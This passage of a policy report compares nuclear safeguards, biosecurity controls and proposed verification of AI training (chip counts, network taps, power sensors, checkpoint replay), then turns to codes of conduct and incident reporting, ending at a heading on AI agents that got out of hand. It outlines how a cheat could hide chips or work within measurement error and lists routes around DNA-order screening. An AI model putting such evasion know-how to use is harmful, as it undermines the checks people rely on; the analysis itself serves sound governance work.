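3. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They check many containers roughly, in case someone has emptied a few, and a random selection precisely, in case someone has taken a little from each.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material. If nobody has, the last measurement still holds.
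5. Inspectors usually return after one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They also make some visits at random times.
6. If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation and may measure again. In serious cases it reports the state to the UN Security Council.

A state that lies in its declaration has to make the lie detailed and consistent with all its other records. Syria, for example, said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and the IAEA cited the mismatch when it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

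The agency sets its goals in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material with which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, quotes a common description of it as enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The figures allow for material lost in manufacture. Critics think they are too high, and *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut them about eightfold, to around 1 kg for plutonium.

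### Why a large plant can't account for everything

Inspectors check a plant's accounts with a simple balance:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − removals − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, the answer would be zero. In practice, powder sticks inside equipment, some plutonium goes out with the waste, and every instrument has some measurement error.

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. Its measurements could then be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. These numbers are realistic. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) puts 8 kg at about 0.1% of the yearly plutonium at Japan's large Rokkasho plant, and typical measurement errors at around 1%.

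A little statistics makes the problem look worse. Treat the 80 kg as one standard deviation. If inspectors will tolerate a false alarm 5% of the time, they have to set the alarm at a shortfall of about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). Someone who steals 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. For a 95% chance of catching the thief, the loss has to reach

E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative error and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through between stocktakes. Here that gives 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000, or about 263 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs.

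Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA admitted it couldn't meet its goal of a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. The agency adopted a looser standard based on what its instruments could do, and later dropped that too.

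More frequent stocktaking would let inspectors detect smaller losses. The plant would handle about 154 kg in a week, so by the same formula inspectors who took stock weekly could detect the sudden loss of about 5 kg. But stopping a large plant, cleaning out the equipment and measuring everything takes about a week, so weekly stocktaking would leave no time to run the plant.

Real plants have had this trouble. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai-mura in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it probably powder stuck inside its sealed work boxes. The IAEA wanted to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190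 kg of plutonium. Lyman credits the plant's accountants with noticing before the safety staff did, but that was eight months after the leak began.

Nobody has shown that anyone stole plutonium in these cases, but they show that a large discrepancy can last a long time even at a plant that inspectors visit regularly. Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness, though Kuperman and colleagues point out that they can't cover all the pipes, valves and tanks in a reprocessing plant. Most nuclear sites are easier to check because their fuel is in solid assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count.

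### Secret sites

Even good accounts of declared material don't reveal undeclared factories. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq had come close to making a bomb at secret sites while the IAEA was inspecting its declared ones. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice. According to Baker, more than half of the states without nuclear weapons had accepted one by 2023.

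Baker finds that inspectors depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, to know where to look. The inspectors' role is then to confirm the tip in a way that other countries will believe, because few governments would punish a country based only on a rival's intelligence. Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version of the system. That is encouraging, but the record wouldn't include a bomb programme that went undetected.

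Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee a response. The IAEA can't impose sanctions, so it reports to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Reports on Iran did lead to sanctions and, in 2015, to a deal that limited its nuclear work. Inspectors found that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 because it thought the terms were too weak. Iran then gradually stopped complying and now keeps inspectors out of nearly all its sites.

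### The plans of 1946

The Americans' original idea was international ownership rather than safeguards. In March 1946, a group led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, advised Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, against relying on inspection. The group argued that inspectors could never be sure what a country's own enrichment plants were for. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Under this Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

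Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls were set up. It was also secretly building a bomb, and it didn't want foreign inspectors or an authority in which the Americans and their allies could outvote it.

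The growing Cold War made agreement harder, but the order of the steps would have been a problem even between friendlier countries. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory first, in return for American disarmament later. An AI agreement could fail for the same reason if it required China to accept inspectors now but let American companies keep their lead until the inspectors were satisfied.

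### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required much less. It let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. The others promised never to acquire any and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Two changes made this possible. A retired diplomat who took part in the negotiations recalled that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened governments into taking the danger seriously. The superpowers had also become able to destroy each other. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that both saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons only after that point. Many smaller states gained as well, since a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours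 don't have it either.

Critics have always called the treaty unfair. It divides countries into two classes by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967, and requires full safeguards only of those that had not. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have cut their arsenals since the Cold War, but China's has grown, and none of the five has given up its weapons. India refused to join and built a bomb, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Israel and Pakistan also stayed out, and North Korea left.

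These complaints are fair, but nearly every country has stayed in, so an unequal agreement can last if the weaker side gets something it values. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that copies this bargain for AI. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. A country without an AI industry might accept these terms, but China would have much less reason to, because it already has advanced models and is learning to make its own chips.

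### Why biologists can't keep the same accounts

A bacterium that divides every half hour can in principle produce a trillion descendants in 20 hours. A thief needs only a trace of a dangerous microbe, so little that no stocktake would reveal the loss, so the nuclear concept of a "significant quantity" would have no practical meaning for anthrax. Many pathogens can also be found in soil or sick animals. Harris writes in *Dual-Use Threats* that the equipment is spread across universities, companies and even amateur laboratories, and that nearly all of it has ordinary uses.

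The Biological Weapons Convention deals with this by banning agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. That wording covers organisms nobody has made yet, but under it the same flask of bacteria may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. The convention has no inspectorate. Its support office had three full-time staff in 2024, and members are supposed to report yearly on their own laboratories.

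This system failed badly. At its peak, the secret Soviet weapons programme employed about 65,000 people, many at sites that also did civilian research. Outsiders learned its true size only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

Members of the convention then spent years negotiating a protocol for declarations and site visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. An American ambassador said that a cheating country could still hide significant work at sites it had no duty to declare. Harris reports that government departments also wanted to protect secret defence research and the drug industry. These objections conflict, because stricter inspections would catch more cheats but expose more secrets. Chemical companies have secrets too, yet their governments had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years earlier. The case against inspecting biologists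 was therefore partly political, although biological work is harder to check.

### Registers and DNA orders

Without international inspectors, governments control access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. In the United States, anyone who holds one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins has to register with the federal government and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the staff who handle them. This is one of the few American rules on dangerous biology that apply equally to private companies and universities. Britain has a similar register. The UN Security Council has required all states to control such materials since 2004, but Harris found it unclear how well they do so.

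More than 40 countries also coordinate their export controls informally through the Australia Group. If one member refuses to sell a fermenter to a suspicious buyer, the others consult it before approving the same sale. These measures make theft and purchase harder, but they can't show that a registered laboratory has kept all its microbes, and they miss anyone who makes a virus from synthetic DNA.

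DNA suppliers are best placed to stop people from obtaining dangerous DNA. When a customer sends a genetic sequence, the company compares it with known dangerous ones before making the DNA. It may also check who the customer is and why they want it. Major American and European suppliers began doing this voluntarily in 2009. Software called SecureDNA can now compare an order with a list of hazards without revealing the order to the list's holder or the list to the supplier, which removes one reason for companies to refuse to screen.

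Chan and colleagues describe several ways around the screening:

- **Redesign.** AI tools can write a new sequence for a dangerous protein that looks unlike the original. Researchers found that existing software didn't reliably catch such designs, and warned the suppliers before publishing. Updated software does much better.
- **Split orders.** A buyer can order harmless-looking fragments from several companies and join them later. No company sees the whole sequence.
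- **Benchtop machines.** A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser needs no supplier, so the screening would have to be inside the machine.

Companies could catch many split orders by comparing records, and manufacturers could build screening into their machines. But a supplier that pays for both may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a rule requiring these steps has to cover every supplier.

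American policy falls short of that. The NIH's November 2026 notice will require scientists with its grants to use suppliers that follow the federal screening policy, starting in July 2027. This will put pressure on companies that want university customers, but a buyer with private money and bad intentions can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

### Five agreements compared

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security agreements to see what an AI agreement could learn from them.

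| Agreement | How members check on one another | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Accounts, inspections, seals and cameras | An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, before inspectors found it |
| START treaties between the US and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Shared data, satellites and inspections | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
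| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, and "challenge" inspections that a state can't refuse | Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Members share information; no inspections | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members report on themselves | The Soviet Union hid a huge weapons programme |

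Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification, and the Soviet biological programme is evidence for this. But other countries knew about Russia's and Syria's breaches and couldn't agree on a response or force a change, a problem that better inspectors would not have solved. Russia, for example, protected Syria in the Security Council.

The comparison also suggests a trade-off over membership. Wassenaar has dozens of members and decides everything by consensus, so a single member can block the updates its lists need as technology changes. The START treaties had only two parties and could be very detailed, but they depended on relations between the two. The last one, New START, expired in February 2026.

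### Counting chips

Advanced AI chips look like a good material to control. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each chip is a solid object that can carry a serial number, so inspectors could count chips as they count nuclear fuel assemblies, without the measurement errors that occur at plutonium plants.

A chip doesn't give off radiation, though, and a building full of them looks much like any other data centre. Hospitals, banks and weather forecasters use the same chips, so owning them doesn't prove that someone is doing dangerous research. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which hurts harmless customers as well as military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if exporters could verify how buyers used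 the chips, the government might not need such broad bans.

To estimate how many chips a cheat would have to hide, suppose each one performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The table shows how long a hidden group would take to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Power needed |
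|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 10 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | About 1 month | 140 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to conceal from anyone with satellite pictures and electricity records. One with 1,000 could fit inside an ordinary industrial building but would be too slow to matter. Sites between those sizes are the difficult cases, and a careful cheat would divide the chips among several sites.

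The number of chips that counts as dangerous will also change over time. The IAEA has been able to use the same threshold for plutonium, 8 kg, for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an agreement that tolerated 10,000 hidden chips at first would have to tolerate no more than 1,250 three years later to give the same protection.

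Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing, and measurement error would limit them as it does at the plutonium plant. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips reports all its work for a year, and inspectors use power meters to check the total. If they can do this to within 1%, about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could remain unexplained. That is more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, so the company could train such a model within the margin of error. However, the hidden model would use only about a hundredth of the computation of the largest model the site could train.

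Copied weights are a more serious weakness in chip controls, and as Hatz notes, nuclear materials have no real equivalent. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new frontier models and limit how many copies someone runs, but they do very little about a capable model whose weights are already public.

### Baker's case for verification

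Baker thinks verification is feasible for one activity, training models on large numbers of specialised chips. For each main obstacle, Baker asks whether nuclear negotiators overcame one at least as bad.

The most obvious obstacle to inspection is secrecy, because AI companies don't want foreign inspectors near their code. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. They also stationed 30 monitors outside a few of each other's missile factories to check what came out of the gates, without going inside. Baker expects similar compromises for data centres if engineers can develop ways to inspect chips without revealing the data on them.

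Cost is less of a worry. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same or less. The companies building them could easily afford this.

The last obstacle is that no government has accepted such inspections before. Baker proposes starting with limited inspections, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors visited research reactors before they visited every nuclear site in a country, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

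Two years later, Baker and colleagues worked out in more detail what AI inspectors would have to confirm: that declared training happened as the company described, that the resulting models passed any required tests, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody had a large hidden collection of chips. They propose six largely independent ways to check.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
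|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip records traces of its own work | A state may not trust the other's chips, and old ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and looks for undeclared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared work accounts for the energy used | Measurement error, and several unsolved technical problems |
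| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report cheating safely | Few may know, and those may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The sensors are combined with sampling. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model. Inspectors pick a few of these copies at random and repeat the next stretch of training from each one on a small, secure set of computers that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, that stretch probably happened as declared. Inspectors can catch large-scale cheating this way without checking everything, much as they can by weighing only some of the containers, and the company's model weights never leave the secure site.

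According to the report, someone could probably defeat the methods that rely on chips and devices until engineers have done much more research and testing. The methods that rely on people are ready now, but their record is mixed. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme only after it had run for about 16 years.

### Critics of an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI, and many researchers have examined the idea since. Hatz finds that most of them stress its limits. Some of their objections repeat the general case against nuclear comparisons. Others concern inspection: the IAEA struggles to enforce its rules, software is hard to monitor, and AI changes faster than international bodies do.

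The objection about software is weaker against Baker's plan than against most others because the inspectors would start with chips, but it becomes strong again if they have to judge whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against an objective standard, and that AI has nothing comparable for spotting harmful behaviour in advance. Two honest teams of AI testers may disagree about whether a model can help someone make a virus, while two laboratories will agree on how much plutonium is in a sample.

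An AI inspectorate should therefore begin with rules about quantities. If the research Baker and colleagues call for succeeds, inspectors could plausibly verify a rule requiring notice of training runs above a set size, but they could not yet verify a ban on dangerous models. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that others must work out whether a rule inspectors can verify would make people safer.

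The objection about speed is harder to answer. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA took about six years to adopt the Additional Protocol, and many states took much longer to accept it. An AI agreement with a fixed threshold for a large training run would be out of date in far less time than that. Its members would have to let technical staff revise the threshold within agreed limits, without a new treaty each time. Governments are usually reluctant to hand over that power.

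Inspection can also do harm. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose trade secrets and give too much power to whoever controls the monitoring devices, especially if the same devices can switch chips off. They would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Countries that aren't seeking weapons can also worry about secrets. In 2004 Brazil, which had given up its pursuit of nuclear weapons, hid its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind walls and coverings to protect the design. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on terms for inspections later that year.

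### Where the talks stand

An agreement that restrained frontier AI would have to include the United States and China. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step gave either country a way to check on the other. On 11 September, Hendrix (2026) noted in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet about two weeks later. As of early December, the two countries had no agreement allowing inspectors to examine AI development in either one.

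Boudreaux and colleagues don't expect a lasting agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. The superpowers reached such an understanding about nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI, or whether anyone would recognise it in time.

Britain is seeking agreement in a wider group, the G20, through Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact. The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes the United States, China and the EU. But the compact is still an outline, and it doesn't create an inspectorate or set consequences for countries that refuse outside checks. The G20 also works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

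Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress on a global system may become possible only after a crisis. Nuclear history fits this fairly well, since negotiations became serious after the Cuban Missile Crisis and inspectors got wider powers after Iraq. But a crisis doesn't produce trained inspectors or working sensors. Baker advises building a limited system beforehand, whose powers governments can extend quickly once they want to. Two friendly countries could begin by counting the chips in a few of each other's data centres and testing the network taps and power sensors there, paying a team of engineers to try to fool the devices.

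## Norms of conduct, accident reports and penalties

Inspectors and reviewers see only a small part of what happens in a laboratory, so oversight also depends on whether the people who work there refuse dangerous work, admit their accidents and report colleagues who break the rules. Scientists have tried to encourage this with declarations and codes of conduct. But ignoring a code usually has consequences only if a funder, a court or an employer is willing to impose them.

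### Physicists who objected to the bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and he left that December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. By his own account, security officers had a file accusing him of spying, and although he could show that most of it was false, he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure therefore didn't slow the work or start an argument about it.

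James Franck tried to change the policy from inside. He had taken a wartime post in Chicago on condition that he could tell senior officials his views on using the bomb. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven scientists, including Szilárd, that opposed a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that other countries would be able to make the bomb within a few years, and that an attack without warning would destroy the trust needed for international control.

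Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't get a meeting with the secretary of war. A few days later four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima in August.

The committee's arguments had more effect after the war, when scientists could make them in public. They lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and the Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. How much Franck's report contributed to this is unclear, but some physicists had already worked out their position when the debate began.

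In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others warned governments that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later Rotblat helped bring 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to the village of Pugwash in Canada. They met privately and spoke for themselves rather than for their governments. The meetings have continued ever since.

In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests. Soviet leaders took up the idea in official talks, but the two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, so the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

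Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. They hadn't stopped the superpowers from building more than 60,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, and leaders had their own reasons for signing the treaties that people credit to Pugwash. But negotiators benefited because their scientists had already discussed the technical problems with the other side. Chinese and Western AI scientists have begun similar meetings, which cost little and could be just as useful if their governments ever want an agreement.

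### Codes of conduct and ethics training

Biologists have put more effort into written codes. The best-known recent example is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021. Researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University drafted them with a network of national science academies, which endorsed them that July. The guidelines contain ten principles for institutions to adapt into their own codes, but no penalties. The principles include that scientists should know the relevant laws, consider how others could misuse their work and train their students to do the same. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention discussed the guidelines at a review conference in 2022 but didn't adopt them.

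There is little good evidence that codes and training change behaviour. In 2016 Ana Marušić and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of ways to prevent research misconduct, with a total of 9,571 participants. Training improved people's attitudes towards ethical problems, but had little or only a short-lived effect on their knowledge. Practical exercises did reduce plagiarism. Most of the studies were weak, and few measured what researchers later did in their own work.

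An experiment on programmers was even less encouraging. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers to make decisions in 11 imagined cases. The decisions of participants who were told to consider the code of ethics of the main American computing society were no different from those of the other participants.

Neither result rules out a slower effect. A code may give a junior scientist who wants to object something to cite, and a survey wouldn't detect that. Doctors who break medicine's codes of conduct can lose their licence to practise. Biologists and programmers don't need a licence, so a code for them is much closer to advice.

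### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, and his colleagues published five ethical principles for altering the genes of human embryos. The same week, the public learned that he had already altered embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. A third child was born the next year.

He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The children's fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing the sperm, so the embryos had little to gain from editing. The changes in the twins also didn't match the natural mutation that gives some people resistance to HIV, and nobody knew what effects those changes would have.

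China had rules against this. Jia (2020), in *Research ethics*, recorded a discussion among Chinese scientists and ethicists after the scandal. The bioethicist Xiaomei Zhai pointed to rules on assisted reproduction from 2003 and on stem cells from 2004. The 2003 rules barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but clinics that broke them risked little more than administrative penalties. Another bioethicist, Renzong Qiu, said officials had not effectively enforced the health ministry's rules on ethical review.

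The participants gave several reasons for this. Hospital ethics committees varied a lot in quality, and several ministries shared responsibility, which left gaps between them. Some scientists and policymakers also saw loose rules as an advantage for Chinese science.

It is unclear whether an ethics committee ever considered the project. Jia said during the discussion that the board of a Shenzhen hospital had approved it, although its members didn't know enough about gene editing. The hospital denied this, and provincial investigators concluded in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged the approval. If the investigators were right, better-trained committee members would have made no difference, and someone outside the hospital needed to check that the certificate was real.

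Quite a few people knew what He Jiankui was planning. Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate in Texas, was present when some of the parents consented. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing specialist at Stanford, heard about the plan early in 2018, told He that it was reckless, and thought he might have talked him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy that April. Mello wrote back that he disapproved and didn't want to hear more.

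Those who objected did so in private. They had learned of the plan in confidence, no law required them to report it, and a scientist in California had no obvious office to call about an experiment in Shenzhen. Stanford later cleared its researchers because they hadn't taken part and had raised their concerns with He. That may be fair to them as individuals, but it also means the norm they followed didn't require them to tell anyone who could have stopped the work. In 2021 advisers to the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report such experiments.

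He Jiankui's punishment was severe. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, because no law specifically made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China made it a crime in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In the discussion that Jia recorded, the neurobiologist Mu-ming Poo had warned that more breaches were likely without strict punishment.

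The new law is a better deterrent than the old rules because scientists can now know the penalty in advance. But He Jiankui expected fame and announced his results himself. Heavier penalties are unlikely to stop someone who thinks people will be grateful for the work.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

Most people who cause an accident in a laboratory or power station did not intend harm. Their colleagues elsewhere need to learn what went wrong in time to prevent the same accident.

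In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only about a tenth of full power, and they noticed the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned in an internal memo that the same error at full power could damage the fuel, but the company didn't tell the other plants. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

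American nuclear companies responded that December by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of unusual events and sends the lessons to every plant. About every two years, it also sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Many members work at other companies' plants, so they know what good work looks like and can spot bad habits that a checklist would miss. INPO grades the plant and tells its owners the result in private.

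Companies take the grades seriously because INPO announces them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives and the industry's shared insurer takes them into account. INPO could also take its criticism of managers to a company's board. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board criticising the company's management, and its top executives left soon afterwards.

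Emergency shutdowns at American plants fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the end of the century. INPO probably caused part of the drop, but the regulator also became stricter in those years, so nobody can say how much. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the reactor's thick steel lid, and both INPO and the regulator had missed it.

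Akhil Bhardwaj proposes this system as a model for AI. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness can push the rest to follow. Nuclear companies felt this dependence strongly after Three Mile Island, when they realised a second accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

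The comparison is useful, but AI companies lack two conditions that nuclear companies had. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions in 1979, so they lost little by showing another company how they ran a reactor. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Nuclear companies also had a federal regulator that could close a plant if peer pressure failed. AI companies could still start by sharing accounts of accidents, which would reveal far less than a two-week visit.

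### Accidents in laboratories and clinics

For decades, American biologists have had to report accidents with recombinant DNA. The draft NIH biosafety policy of August 2026 would extend this requirement to toxins and natural microbes that cause disease. The changes below come from a comparison the NIH (2026) published with the draft.

| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the NIH has to hear about | Significant accidents, illnesses and violations, within 30 days; exposures at the higher containment levels, immediately | Possible infections, releases that could endanger the community, everything that goes wrong at the two highest containment levels, and any violation |
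| Minor accidents, such as a mouse bite with no special treatment | Not clearly separated | The institution deals with them and doesn't tell the NIH |
| What the public can see | Reports that someone requests under freedom-of-information law | Every report, including those on minor accidents, on the institution's website |
| Form of the report | Any; the NIH recommends a template | A required template |

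The required template may be the most useful change because it could let researchers compare accidents across laboratories and find out which procedures cause the most trouble.

Publishing every report could discourage reporting, because a university that encourages its staff to report every bite and spill will look more dangerous than one where staff keep quiet. INPO keeps its grades private for this reason. American pilots can send reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually won't penalise them for an unintentional error that they reported promptly. But people who live near a laboratory can reasonably expect to know what has escaped from it. The NIH could satisfy them by publishing serious incidents individually and minor ones only as yearly totals.

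In stem cell research, dangerous accidents mostly happen to patients. A company testing a stem cell treatment under American drug rules must tell the Food and Drug Administration within seven days if the treatment may have caused an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. Clinics selling unproven treatments cause the most accidents, but they often stay outside this system. In 2017 eye specialists reported that three women had lost much or all of their sight after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes. Other doctors learned of the danger from the specialists who treated the women afterwards, not from the clinic.

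### What a funder can do

Under the US life-science policy of July 2026, a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report this, the US government can end current grants and bar the scientist from federal life-science funding for up to five years. A false statement in a grant application carries the same penalty. Officials may also treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the university.

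A five-year funding ban would end many scientists' careers. Banning a large university would do so much damage that officials would probably hesitate to do it, and everyone involved would know that. Smaller organisations have more to fear. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, passed NIH money to a laboratory in Wuhan that studied bat coronaviruses. The NIH concluded that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which an altered virus grew much faster than expected, and that it had filed a yearly report about two years late. EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025, more than five years after the experiment, the government barred the organisation and its former president from federal funds for five years.

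A penalty for silence also has to outweigh the cost of speaking up. Suppose that reporting an unexpected result would cost a laboratory one year's funding while officials decide what to do, and that hiding it would cost five years' funding if anyone found out. A scientist who cared only about money would do better to report only if the chance of discovery were above

1 / 5 = 20%

If the delay after an honest report were two years, the figure would rise to 40%. Faster decisions by officials would therefore encourage reporting, just as harsher penalties would. The government has weakened the incentive to report by leaving some scientists' grants suspended for well over a year.

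The policy also creates a less obvious threat by telling agencies to state in every grant that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act. Under that law, someone who knowingly gives the government false information to get money may have to pay back three times the amount, and an insider who brings the case can keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. This would give a laboratory technician who knows about a false statement a much stronger reason to report it than any code of conduct does.

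### The Asilomar principles of 2026

In April 2026 more than 100 specialists in AI, biology and nuclear policy met at the Asilomar conference grounds, where biologists had gathered in 1975 and AI researchers in 2017. The organisers then published seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents them as the organisers' own text, based on the participants' discussions, and as the start of a longer process.

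Several of the principles restate aims that few people would oppose, for example that AI must protect human survival and must not spread false information about nuclear or biological weapons. One of the two more demanding principles requires that people can review and override AI advice about nuclear weapons even when they have little time, and that civilian and military authorities can audit the data and logic behind the advice. It adds that armed forces should introduce new command systems only after someone has shown that they make nuclear war less likely, which puts the burden of proof on those who want the systems.

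The other says that AI companies should assess new abilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to build, and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. Berke and colleagues also call the companies "geopolitical actors" and say their legal and financial obligations should reflect the danger.

The 2026 principles include no penalties, tests or deadlines. Unlike the containment levels agreed in 1975, they give a funder or regulator nothing specific to enforce. A government that wanted to adopt them would first have to decide what a company must measure and what result is unacceptable. The organisers describe the principles as an agenda for further work, which is roughly accurate.

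### Three accounts of AI agents that got out of hand

AI companies and testers reported several accidents in the summer of 2026, and their reports show what a reporting system for AI would have to handle.

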